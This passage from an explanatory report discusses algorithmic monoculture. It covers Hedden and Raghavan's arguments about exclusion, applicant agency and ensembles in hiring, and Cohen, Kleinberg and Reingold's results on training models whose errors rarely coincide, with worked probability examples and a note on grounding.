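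A shared algorithm could still leave out the same group every time, but Hedden and Raghavan answer that this depends on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against one group or another, sharing one guarantees that some group gets no jobs. If none has such a bias, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out completely, whereas a mixture of algorithms could shut one out by chance. This is a fair objection to the claim that monoculture always makes exclusion worse, but it doesn't show which situation real employers are in.

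They find that agency, meaning people's ability to improve their own prospects, also gives reasons both for and against using a single algorithm. With many algorithms, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere, but this favours people with the time and money to apply widely. In the résumé simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only twice as likely when all firms used one model. People can also more easily learn to raise their scores on a single algorithm without becoming better workers.

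Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned about the loss of information. Separate algorithms can detect different strengths and give overlooked candidates more chances to prove themselves. They propose an *ensemble*, which combines several algorithms' scores into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired slightly better people than firms with separate algorithms, and both did better than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building an ensemble may be impractical.

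The argument about exclusion works only where the number of places is fixed and nobody can take more than one. Outages and attacks have no such limit. When a model that serves a thousand hospitals fails, no other hospital gains a working model as a result, and the number of hospitals affected depends directly on how many share the model. The same is true of bad medical advice that a model gives to everyone with the same symptoms. Hedden and Raghavan concentrate on hiring and mention computer security only in a footnote. Their remedy could make an outage worse, because if every firm relies on one ensemble, they all stop when it fails.

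### Making errors less alike

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how to train several accurate models from one set of data so that they seldom all fail on the same case. Their mathematical results cover yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and show that the answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but sound finances. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including no one from that group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on it may then reject such people. Training more models on the same sample doesn't help, but a sample of 5,000 applicants lowers the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

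Other errors come from random choices during training. Rerunning the training on the same data with new random choices can then help, if the method is stable enough. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong on a particular case. Let ρ limit how often the prediction for that case changes when the data change but the random choices stay the same. If q is below one half, the chance that all *k* models are wrong is at most

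(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the limit for three models is 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Three fully independent models would all fail only 0.1% of the time.

Training each model on a separate part of the data usually takes fewer resources than making the training that stable. Each model then has less data and may be less accurate, but the models are less likely to fail on the same cases. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this could be worthwhile for decisions such as loans, where an applicant wrongly rejected by one lender can try another.

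Customers of AI companies can test candidate models on their own cases and choose a pair whose errors overlap less, though they can't divide up the training data. They can also give a model information it lacks, usually by supplying relevant documents, which is called *grounding*. The Colombian benchmark paper recommends grounding or better individual models over a majority vote. But a document that every model reads can be wrong, like the false commentary in the simulated markets.
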